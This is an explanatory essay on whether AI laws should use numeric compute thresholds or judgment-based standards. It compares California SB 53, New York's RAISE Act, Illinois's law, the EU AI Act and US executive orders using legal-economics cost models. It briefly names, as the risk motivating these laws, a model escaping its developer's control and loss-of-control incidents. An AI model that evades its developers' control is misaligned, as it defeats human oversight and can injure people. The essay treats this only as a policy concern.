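# Numeric thresholds and judgment-based standards in AI regulation

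## What are rules and standards, and which kind do AI laws use now?

Legal provisions take two basic forms, rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, so applying it needs little judgment. A judge or an official settles the content of a standard later, when applying it to a particular case. Traffic law is the usual example. "Do not drive faster than 100 km/h" is a rule, and a police officer can enforce it with a radar gun. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, so the officer has to consider the rain and the bend in the road, and may have to defend that judgment in court. The 100 km/h limit is also a numeric threshold, or bright line, which is a rule that applies a legal consequence based on whether a measured quantity passes a stated value.

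Regulators of advanced AI face the same choice. Since 2023, the European Union, three US states and two US presidents have adopted measures aimed at a small group of very capable general-purpose models, which American lawmakers usually call frontier models. Policymakers worry that such a model could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Any such measure has to distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Most lawmakers have done this by setting a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, but some have left an official to decide where to draw the line.

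Most provisions fall somewhere between a rule and a standard. A speed limit with an exception for genuine emergencies is a rule that contains a standard, and "reasonable speed" becomes more like a rule once courts have repeatedly held that 80 km/h in thick fog is too fast. AI statutes are mixed in the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The 72-hour limit is a rule, but the period can start when the developer learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and two competent lawyers could disagree by days about when that was. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also combines the two forms. It sets numeric thresholds (one incident that kills or gravely injures over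 50 people, or that destroys property worth over $1 billion), but it also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which is a matter of judgment.

### What the numbers measure

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count these operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

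FLOP in this sense are an amount, like kilometres, not a speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both kinds of figure. It required reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and from anyone holding a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum.

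Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because compute is easier to measure and tends to rise with capability. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore misjudge risk if either proxy is inaccurate.

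Lawmakers accept this because the closer a property is to the real target, the harder it is to measure. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and the tests are hard to design. Risk is harder still to measure. Lawmakers could also use the number of parameters or the size of the training dataset, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* ranks compute above both, partly because it tracks performance most closely and is hard for developers to manipulate.

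When a proxy doesn't match the danger it stands for, the law can err in two ways. Over-inclusion means covering cases that the law's purpose does not require, such as a driver doing 110 km/h on a dry, empty motorway. Under-inclusion means missing cases that it does require, such as a driver doing 95 in fog. A compute threshold can cover a large model that poses no serious danger. It can also miss a very capable model that took far less compute to build because its developer derived it from a stronger model, and so inherited much of that model's ability. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, writing in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models, while under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside a regime meant for them. A standard can in principle avoid both errors because the official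 assesses the danger itself, but an official who misjudges the danger will still make one of them.

### Scope triggers and conduct duties

A law on advanced AI needs a scope trigger, which determines which models or companies it covers, and a conduct duty, which determines what those companies must do or avoid. Lawmakers can use a number for one and a judgment for the other. A transport law, for example, might apply to lorries over 3.5 tonnes (a number) and require their owners to keep them in safe condition (a judgment). Much argument about AI law confuses the scope trigger with the conduct duty. The objection that 10^26 is an arbitrary figure is about a scope trigger, while the objection that nobody knows what "reasonable care" means is about a conduct duty, and both could be right about the same statute.

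California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, uses only numbers to determine which developers it covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the online AI legislation archive AGORA, sets two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run intended to pass that figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, is a frontier developer whose annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

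The revenue figure is also a proxy, but for a company's ability to afford the paperwork rather than for danger. The legislature knowingly made the law under-inclusive. It wrote in the statute's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation.

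SB 53's conduct duties are more mixed. Some are rules that apply to every frontier developer, which must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how it protects its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. The statute lets the company decide what to say about each topic. It sets no numeric limit on dangerous capability and imposes no general duty of reasonable care.

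The result falls between a rule and a standard, because the company writes the content itself in advance and must then follow it. In New York, which has the same framework duty, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim. How much a framework constrains a company depends heavily on how specific the company chose to make it, since a vague one is easy to comply with.

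New York and Illinois copied California's scope trigger almost word for word. New York's original act, signed on 19 December 2025, had a similar compute threshold but added a $100 million floor on the cost of training compute and also covered models distilled from larger ones, meaning models trained on a stronger model's outputs. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that removed both additions, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards the three statutes as a de facto national standard because developers release their models in all three states at once.

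The laws differ in their conduct duties. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Only Illinois requires an outside audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a private third party makes that judgment.

The EU AI Act instead starts from a judgment. Under the current consolidated text, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, has such capabilities unless the provider proves otherwise. The European Commission can also designate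 models on its own initiative, including models below that threshold. In the three states, the number decides the matter, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is outside the law however dangerous it turns out to be.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is at the far end of the range, with no number in its scope trigger. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The stakes are lower than in the other cases because participation is voluntary. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, and the order rules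 out any licensing requirement. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers don't participate or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

### The main instruments in late 2026

| Instrument | Status | Scope trigger | Conduct duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Judgment, backed by a number: "high impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission may also designate | Mostly judgment: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep cybersecurity adequate |
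| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Number: more than 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million revenue | Mixed: framework on ten topics with content left to the company; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Number: same two figures as California | Mixed: same framework; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership disclosure every two years |
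| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Number: same two figures as California | Mixed: same framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly independent audit |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Signed June 2026 | Judgment: designation by the NSA director from a classified benchmark | None binding; voluntary early access for the government |
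| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Number: more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Mostly rules: report training activity, ownership and protection of model weights, and safety-test results |

The American figure comes from the last row, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order contained two definitions. The first was a standard, covering models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a chemical or biological weapon. The second was the number, which the order gave as a placeholder until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions. Three state statutes still use that number.

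Lopes Maldonado argues that 10^26 has no strong technical basis. That seems right if the figure is meant to measure danger, since nobody had shown that models become hazardous at that point. The figure did serve to identify models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. No model on the market had crossed it when the order appeared, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the largest training runs of the following year at about half of it. But it no longer serves that purpose once frontier models routinely exceed it. The separate figure for biological data is a thousand times lower, which suggests that the drafters already doubted that one quantity of compute could mean the same thing in every field.

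California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria and is inexpensive to apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". Companies can game them by stopping just short of the threshold or by reaching the same capability in a way that the compute count leaves out. Judgment is harder to game, because an assessor can examine what the model does, not just its compute figure. But two assessors may reach different answers about the same model, and a regulator that relies on companies for its information and future staff may drift towards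 serving their interests, which political scientists call capture.

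## When is a rule better than a standard?

Legal scholars have mostly answered this question by comparing economic costs, as Ehrlich and Posner did in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). They argued that a precise law takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to collect information and agree on details, but saves work later, because people can tell what it requires and have less to dispute in court. A precise law also fits some cases badly, because lawmakers can't foresee everything. On this view, lawmakers should add precision until the drawbacks of adding more outweigh the benefits, which will happen sooner for some subjects than for others.

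### Diver's three tests

Nine years later, Colin Diver, a law professor at Boston University, built on their list of costs in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). He argued that a good rule is transparent, accessible and congruent. A rule is transparent if its words mean the same thing to everyone who must follow it, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much trouble, and congruent if it produces the results its drafters intended.

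Diver compared the American rule that grounded commercial pilots on their sixtieth birthday with two alternatives. One would ground any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. The other would use tables that combine age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit is unambiguous, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" comes closest to what the regulator cares about, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would require a lot of time and medical data.

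Attempts to fix a rule or standard tend to move the problem elsewhere. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts fit pilots over 60, it has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a test of running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable doesn't help much unless the regulator also specifies how much each one counts.

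A compute threshold is like an age limit in that it is clear but only loosely tied to danger. The EU's phrase "high impact capabilities" is more like "unreasonable risk", a standard that requires judgment to apply.

Diver distrusted general answers, but he identified conditions that favour one form or the other. Transparent rules suit conduct that is easy to conceal, such as unsafe shipments of hazardous chemicals. They also suit agencies with heavy caseloads. Of four federal agencies he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent standard for setting penalties. Flexible wording suits subjects where misclassifying a case does great damage. It also suits licensing, where an official must predict how a complex activity will turn out instead of judging a single act.

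He expected large legislatures to prefer vague wording, since members who disagree about details can still agree on "unreasonable risk". The three American state laws instead used a numeric threshold to define their scope, probably because their sponsors could borrow a figure from a federal order instead of negotiating a new one.

Any rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, repeats his comparison between a limit of 55 miles an hour and an instruction to drive safely. If the police waived the limit for every driver who was driving safely, each stop would become an argument about safety, and the vaguer instruction would in effect replace the limit. Lawmakers who want the benefits of a rule have to let officials apply it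 in some cases where it gives the wrong answer.

A law can fail if its rules misfire too much. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to collect royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. The drafters assumed that digital tape would become the normal household format. They defined the covered devices in great detail and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply, because the player copied its music from a hard drive. The Act was obsolete within a decade because its drafters had written a precise definition around the wrong technology.

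A determined party can also look for gaps in a rule. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a full orbit, so the ban did not cover it. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

### Kaplow's cost comparison

Diver compared laws by their precision. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared them by whether lawmakers settle the content before people act or leave it until afterwards. Complexity is a separate matter from this timing, and Kaplow (1997) covers them in different parts of *General Characteristics of Rules*. Diver's tables, for example, are a very complicated rule. The distinction is useful in AI policy because someone who finds a threshold of 10^26 operations too crude may want a more detailed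 rule, with different figures for different kinds of model, rather than a standard.

Timing determines how often somebody has to pay for the same information. Call the cost of writing a rule R and the cost of applying it once r. Writing a standard costs S, and applying it once costs s. Usually R is larger than S, because the authors of a rule have to do their research in advance. Usually s is larger than r, because each decision under a standard needs some research of its own. After n decisions the rule has cost R + nr and the standard S + ns. The rule is therefore cheaper when

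n(s − r) > R − S

In a hypothetical case, a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per decision to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million per decision to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $990,000 per decision, so it breaks even after about nine decisions.

| Decisions | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10.05 million | $6 million |
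| 9 | $10.09 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $10.1 million | $11 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $101 million |

Those decisions have to come before the rule needs rewriting. If new technology forces the regulator to rewrite it after five decisions, the regulator will have spent $10.05 million, compared with $6 million under the standard.

A cost of $1 million per decision is plausible. US law requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions "significantly affecting" the environment, and agencies have to decide what that means project by project. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites a 2014 government estimate that a statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million. The average statement took 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. Kaplow's inequality omits delay, which would matter to a company waiting to release a model at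 least as much as the money.

Companies as well as officials apply the law, since a company has to work out what the law requires before it acts. Kaplow counts the cost of that work too. He adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. Wrong decisions also do harm, whether the law covers too much or too little.

Adding these costs can reverse the result. Suppose a company spends $20,000 per decision on advice under the rule and $500,000 under the standard. The rule puts one model in five in the wrong category, the standard puts one in ten there, and a mistake costs society $3 million on average. Including administration, each decision then costs $630,000 under the rule and $1.8 million under the standard, so the rule becomes cheaper overall at the eighth decision instead of the tenth. But if an average mistake costs $30 million, the standard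 is cheaper however many decisions there are, because the rule's extra mistakes cost $3 million per decision and it saves only $1.47 million on administration and advice. The rule and the standard cost the same per decision when an average mistake costs about $14.7 million.

A serious mistake about frontier AI could cost far more than that, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on which leads to fewer serious errors, and much less on administrative savings. The example doesn't settle which does, because it assumes that officials applying a standard make errors half as often as a numeric threshold produces them. Officials with little expertise might make errors more often than the threshold would.

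The three states borrowed their compute thresholds ready-made, so R was close to zero, contrary to the usual assumption that rules are expensive to write. A rule that is cheap both to write and to apply is better than a standard in Kaplow's comparison from the first decision. But skipping the research still has a cost, because a poorly chosen figure will put more models in the wrong category.

### How uncertainty changes the care that firms take

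A firm may also behave differently under a vague standard than under a clear rule. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found that uncertainty can make a firm take too much care or too little. They published the best-known analysis of this effect in 1986, having set out the mathematics in an earlier working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985).

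Let x be the risk that a firm imposes on others, B(x) the firm's benefit from running that risk, and L(x) the expected harm. Society does best at a level x*, where a little more risk would add exactly as much harm as benefit. If the law forbids any risk above x* and everyone knows it, the firm chooses x*. Now suppose the firm cannot tell where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the chance that the court will find x too risky and make the firm pay for the whole harm. The firm's expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* a small increase in risk changes it at the rate

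[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where the prime marks show rates of change. The part before the minus sign is a temptation to take more risk, because the firm may escape liability and so expects to pay for only some of the added harm. The part after it is a reason for caution, because a safer firm is less likely to have to pay anything at all. If the caution outweighs the temptation, the firm takes more care than society needs.

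In a hypothetical case, a company's product has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and 1% is the best level of risk for society. Cutting the risk to 0.9% would prevent $100,000 of expected harm but cost slightly more than that. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find 1% too risky, so its expected liability is $500,000.

If courts mostly agree, cutting the risk to 0.9% might lower the company's chance of losing to 40%. Its expected liability would fall by $140,000 to $360,000, so the company would make the cut even though it costs society more than it is worth. If judges' views are widely scattered, letting the risk rise to 1.1% might raise the chance of losing only to 52%. Expected liability would rise by $72,000, but the company would save nearly $100,000 on precautions, so it would take the extra risk.

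Too much care is the more common result in this model. Schwartz (1998) concludes in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry that reviews the research, that excessive care will dominate unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal. Kahan and Grady deny that uncertainty produces excessive care at all. Kahan imagined a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is the best height for society, but courts mistakenly demand eleven feet. If the owner builds ten feet and has to pay only for harm from balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs more than it saves, so the owner leaves it off. In Calfee and Craswell's own equations, too, uncertainty can produce too little care but never too much when a firm pays only for the harm caused by falling short of the standard.

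Schwartz suggests that courts may limit damages in this way when they can tell which harm the missing precaution would have prevented, and award damages for all the harm when they can't. AI accidents would often fall into the second group, because showing that one more month of testing would have stopped a particular person from misusing a model is much harder than measuring a fence. Schwartz also found hardly any evidence of how often courts make such errors or how firms respond, so the theory describes possible effects but not their size.

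Frontier AI gives some reason to worry more about too little care than too much. Calfee and Craswell found too little care most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, as it presumably is for an accident that could kill thousands of people. The state laws also cap fines, while the basic model assumes that a firm found liable pays for all the harm. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Suppose a developer could take a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points and so lowers its chance of a fine by 10 points. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the developer only $100,000 in expected fines. Clearer wording would not fix this, because the fine for violating even a perfectly clear duty would still be at most $1 million. Developers also have lawsuits and their reputations to think about, so their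 real incentive is larger, but the size of the penalty may matter more here than the choice between a rule and a standard.

Companies often want clarity for their own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised firms will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. When regulators concentrate on the worst violations, less certain law raises a firm's chance of punishment, and adjusting its level of care recovers little of the resulting loss, as Baker and Raskolnikov explain in a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI regulator with a small staff would probably concentrate on the worst violations too.

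### What this means for frontier AI

The small number of frontier developers is a reason to prefer a standard. Each releases only a few major models a year, so a regulator may never make enough decisions to justify the cost of a carefully researched rule. Rapid change is another reason, because it makes whatever the regulator writes go out of date sooner.

This argument works better for conduct duties than for scope triggers. Only covered companies have to decide how to comply with a conduct duty, but every developer that might be covered has to find out whether it is, including the many that turn out not to be. Scope therefore requires many more decisions, and the number is rising as more models approach or pass the existing thresholds. A judgment-based scope test would also impose costs on small companies that the legislature never meant to regulate.

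A small number of cases is a problem for standards too. Courts made "reasonable speed" fairly predictable by deciding many driving cases. A duty that applies to a handful of AI developers could stay vague for years, especially if most disputes end in private settlements that nobody else can learn from.

Developers' need to plan ahead is a strong argument for defining a regulation's scope with a number. A developer commits money, staff and computing equipment before a training run begins. At that point it can estimate how much compute the run will use, but not how capable the model will be. If scope depends on capability, the developer may learn only after the run that it should have had safeguards in place from the start. This matters less for duties that begin at release, because by then the developer can test the model.

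A shortage of expertise also favours a rule. If few officials can assess a frontier model, each assessment will be slow and expensive, and a larger share of them will be wrong, whereas an ordinary auditor can check a compute figure against records. Outsiders may also not notice a secret training run, and Diver thought that conduct that is easy to conceal called for clear rules. But a decision to release a new model closely resembles the licensing decisions for which he thought looser standards made sense. Such decisions are few and complicated, and the official has to predict what will happen.

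The prospect of very large harm is usually an argument for a rule, because it is too late after a catastrophe for a court to decide what the developer should have done. That is a good objection to relying on lawsuits alone, but a weaker one to standards in general, because a regulator can apply a standard before release. Large harm also makes it worse for a rule to miss a dangerous model, and Diver thought that flexibility was needed when misclassification would cause serious harm. Whether the stakes favour a rule therefore depends on when officials will apply the standard, and on whether they would recognise the dangerous models that a numeric threshold misses.

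*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, while regulators closely monitor how developers comply and urgently build up their own expertise. Over time, requirements should probably become more specific, such as a rule that tells developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol, although some may be ready for detail sooner than others. The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

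Kaplow's comparison gives this sequence some support. Early decisions under a principle give regulators information they would otherwise have to gather before writing a rule, so the later rule should cost less to produce and contain fewer mistakes. The sequence is weakest in the period before the rule, when regulators have to supervise developers closely. A regulator that lacks expertise can't do that, and developers will then decide for themselves what "safe" means. California's law already lets large developers write the content of their own safety frameworks. If regulators don't learn from those frameworks, they won't be able to replace the principle with a better rule.

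### If AI makes standards cheap to apply

These comparisons assume that judgment is expensive, but AI may make it cheaper. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that prediction technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a broad goal, and a machine would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. For example, a driver might see a speed limit based on the road, the current weather and traffic, and the driver's own experience. The instruction would be as clear as a rule and fit the circumstances as well as a good standard.

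In Kaplow's terms a microdirective is still a rule, since the driver learns its content before acting, but writing millions of very detailed rules becomes cheaper. Microdirectives also require a clear goal and a lot of data. Road accidents happen every day, so a machine can learn which speeds are dangerous in which conditions, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Somebody also still has to decide how much risk is worth how much benefit. If lawmakers don't, the people who build the system will, with less public debate than a legislature would have had.

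O'Keefe and Frazier make a more limited prediction, which they call automated compliance. They expect AI systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and send regulators the required notices. In the earlier example, if the cost of applying the standard fell from $1 million to $100,000 per decision, the break-even point would rise from about nine decisions to 100. At $20,000 it would be 900 decisions, more than a frontier AI regulator is likely to make for a long time. Regulators would need their own automation to keep up, which O'Keefe and Frazier recommend.

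They also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying below a set level. Legislators could then pass a demanding law early without immediately imposing its full cost on small companies. But the public would go without the law's protection in the meantime, and the models that make compliance cheap may be the same ones that make the law urgent. Somebody would also have to decide when the cost had fallen far enough. Companies know their own costs best, and those that would rather not comply would have a reason to overstate them.

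The law professor Paul Ohm expects AI to bring the burden of most regulation close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of it will remain, and they point out that expecting costs to fall later doesn't settle what lawmakers should do now. Their forecast seems safer, because compliance costs include redesigning a product or delaying its release as well as paperwork. AI can plainly take over the paperwork, but doing it faster won't reduce the other costs.

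Cheap legal advice from AI can also be wrong. A developer that uses AI to judge whether its precautions are reasonable still has to guess whether a court will agree, so the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell described remains. A regulator could remove that uncertainty by promising to accept an approved system's answers. But companies would then know the content of the law before they acted, and they could search the system for weaknesses, as the Soviet Union did with the words "in orbit".

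## How long does a compute threshold stay accurate, and who can change it?

Kaplow's comparison favours a rule only if officials can apply it enough times before it needs rewriting, so the case for a compute threshold depends on how quickly it goes out of date. The American threshold of 10^26 operations aged quickly. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it in February 2025, less than sixteen months after President Biden's order, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported by the Center for Data Innovation.

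That speed fits the longer trend. The compute used to train the largest systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At that pace, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest model when it takes effect will be about a tenth of the size of the largest run 20 months later.

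### Why the same compute buys more capability each year

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and by about six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, it would slightly exceed the threshold.

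Among models built with similar methods, compute predicts performance well. Researchers describe the relationship with scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. A simple version is

L = aC^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the data. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, observes that a meaningful advance usually takes about ten times the compute of the previous generation. Small differences in compute therefore mean very little. With the same exponent, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have only about 1% less error than one trained with 9 × 10^25, yet the three state laws cover one and ignore the other.

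Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given error. If a new training method achieves with one operation what used to take k, the error becomes a(kC)^(−b), and a model trained with C operations performs like an older model trained with kC. With k = 8, a developer could match an older 10^26 model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The new model would have the capability that the drafters had in mind but would fall below a 10^26 threshold.

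Good measurements of k are hard to find. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a rudimentary image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Some of that 200-fold drop came from cheaper hardware, and a rudimentary image classifier has little in common with a frontier language model. Dean Ball, a policy writer, gives a closer example in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. About a year after the original GPT-4 came out, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. But parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, since a model with an eighteenth of the parameters uses just as much compute if it trains on eighteen times as many tokens. In 2024, Heim found only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency, and their estimates varied widely.

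Developers can also avoid much of the training by starting from an existing model. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists quantization (storing the parameters less precisely), pruning (deleting some of them), and sparse upcycling (reusing a trained model's parameters in a larger design). Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then distils it into a small one with 5 × 10^24 operations. If the law counts only the small model's own training, it falls below both the European and the American thresholds, even though it may do much of what the large one does.

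Improvements made after the main training run further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Heim estimated in 2024 that techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompting could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Heim doubted that such gains could make up for several generations of scaling, but advised regulators to set thresholds low enough to allow for them.

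Developers have since moved more of the computation to the moment when a model answers. A reasoning model may work through many intermediate steps, or produce many answers and choose among them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor President Biden's order counted this computation. It suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that samples and reasons at length. The hundredfold gap is an illustration and not a measured result, but even a tenfold gap would be enough to put such a model below the American threshold. Adding this computation to the legal count would be awkward, because the amount varies with each question and each user's budget, and the developer can't total it before release.

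Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to which of this year's models are the most capable, but a poor one for comparing their capabilities with those of models from three years ago. A fixed threshold relies on comparisons across years, because it applies a figure suited to the models of its time to every later model.

### Why capability doesn't settle risk

A capability can become more or less dangerous as the world changes. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders if they find and repair the flaws first. Heim argues that society may get better at coping with models of a given ability, or may learn from experience that they were never very dangerous. Regulators could then keep or even raise the threshold despite improvements in algorithms.

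Risk also depends on who uses a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts a model that only government agencies use with one open to the public. The two could need different precautions even if their capabilities were identical. The EU AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the Commission consider how many users a model has. The American state laws don't consider the number of users, although a developer's revenue roughly indicates how widely people use its products.

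### How many models pass the thresholds

Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. At that rate, the number would double about every 13 months. The projection covers only models that Epoch classes as notable, so the total would be higher. It also depends on outside estimates, because many developers have stopped publishing their training compute. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 will cover more models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

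Two hundred models could mean fewer than two hundred heavily regulated companies, because one developer can release several models in a year and the American states' revenue test spares smaller companies the heavier duties. The EU's presumption has no such test, so a small developer whose model passes 10^25 must either meet all the systemic-risk duties or persuade the Commission that its model doesn't belong in the category.

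### Should the figure rise or fall?

The growing count is a reason to raise the threshold, and the improvement in algorithms is a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want to watch models that go beyond any seen before, the threshold should rise with the largest training run. If they want to cover every model that could help someone build a particular weapon, it should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce.

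The two approaches diverge quickly. All three thresholds in the table start at 10^26. The table assumes that the largest training run keeps doubling every six months and, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year.

| Years after adoption | Fixed threshold | Threshold that follows the largest model | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
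| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

After three years, the rising threshold is 512 times the falling one. A fixed threshold lies between them and serves neither purpose well, because it covers many models that are no longer unusual and misses smaller ones that have the capabilities that worried the drafters.

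California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went through several definitions of the models it covered. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The added clause guarded against missing dangerous models as the compute needed to reach that capability fell. Within a few months, after companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. This guarded against covering too many models, since it would have excluded more of those above 10^26 as compute got cheaper.

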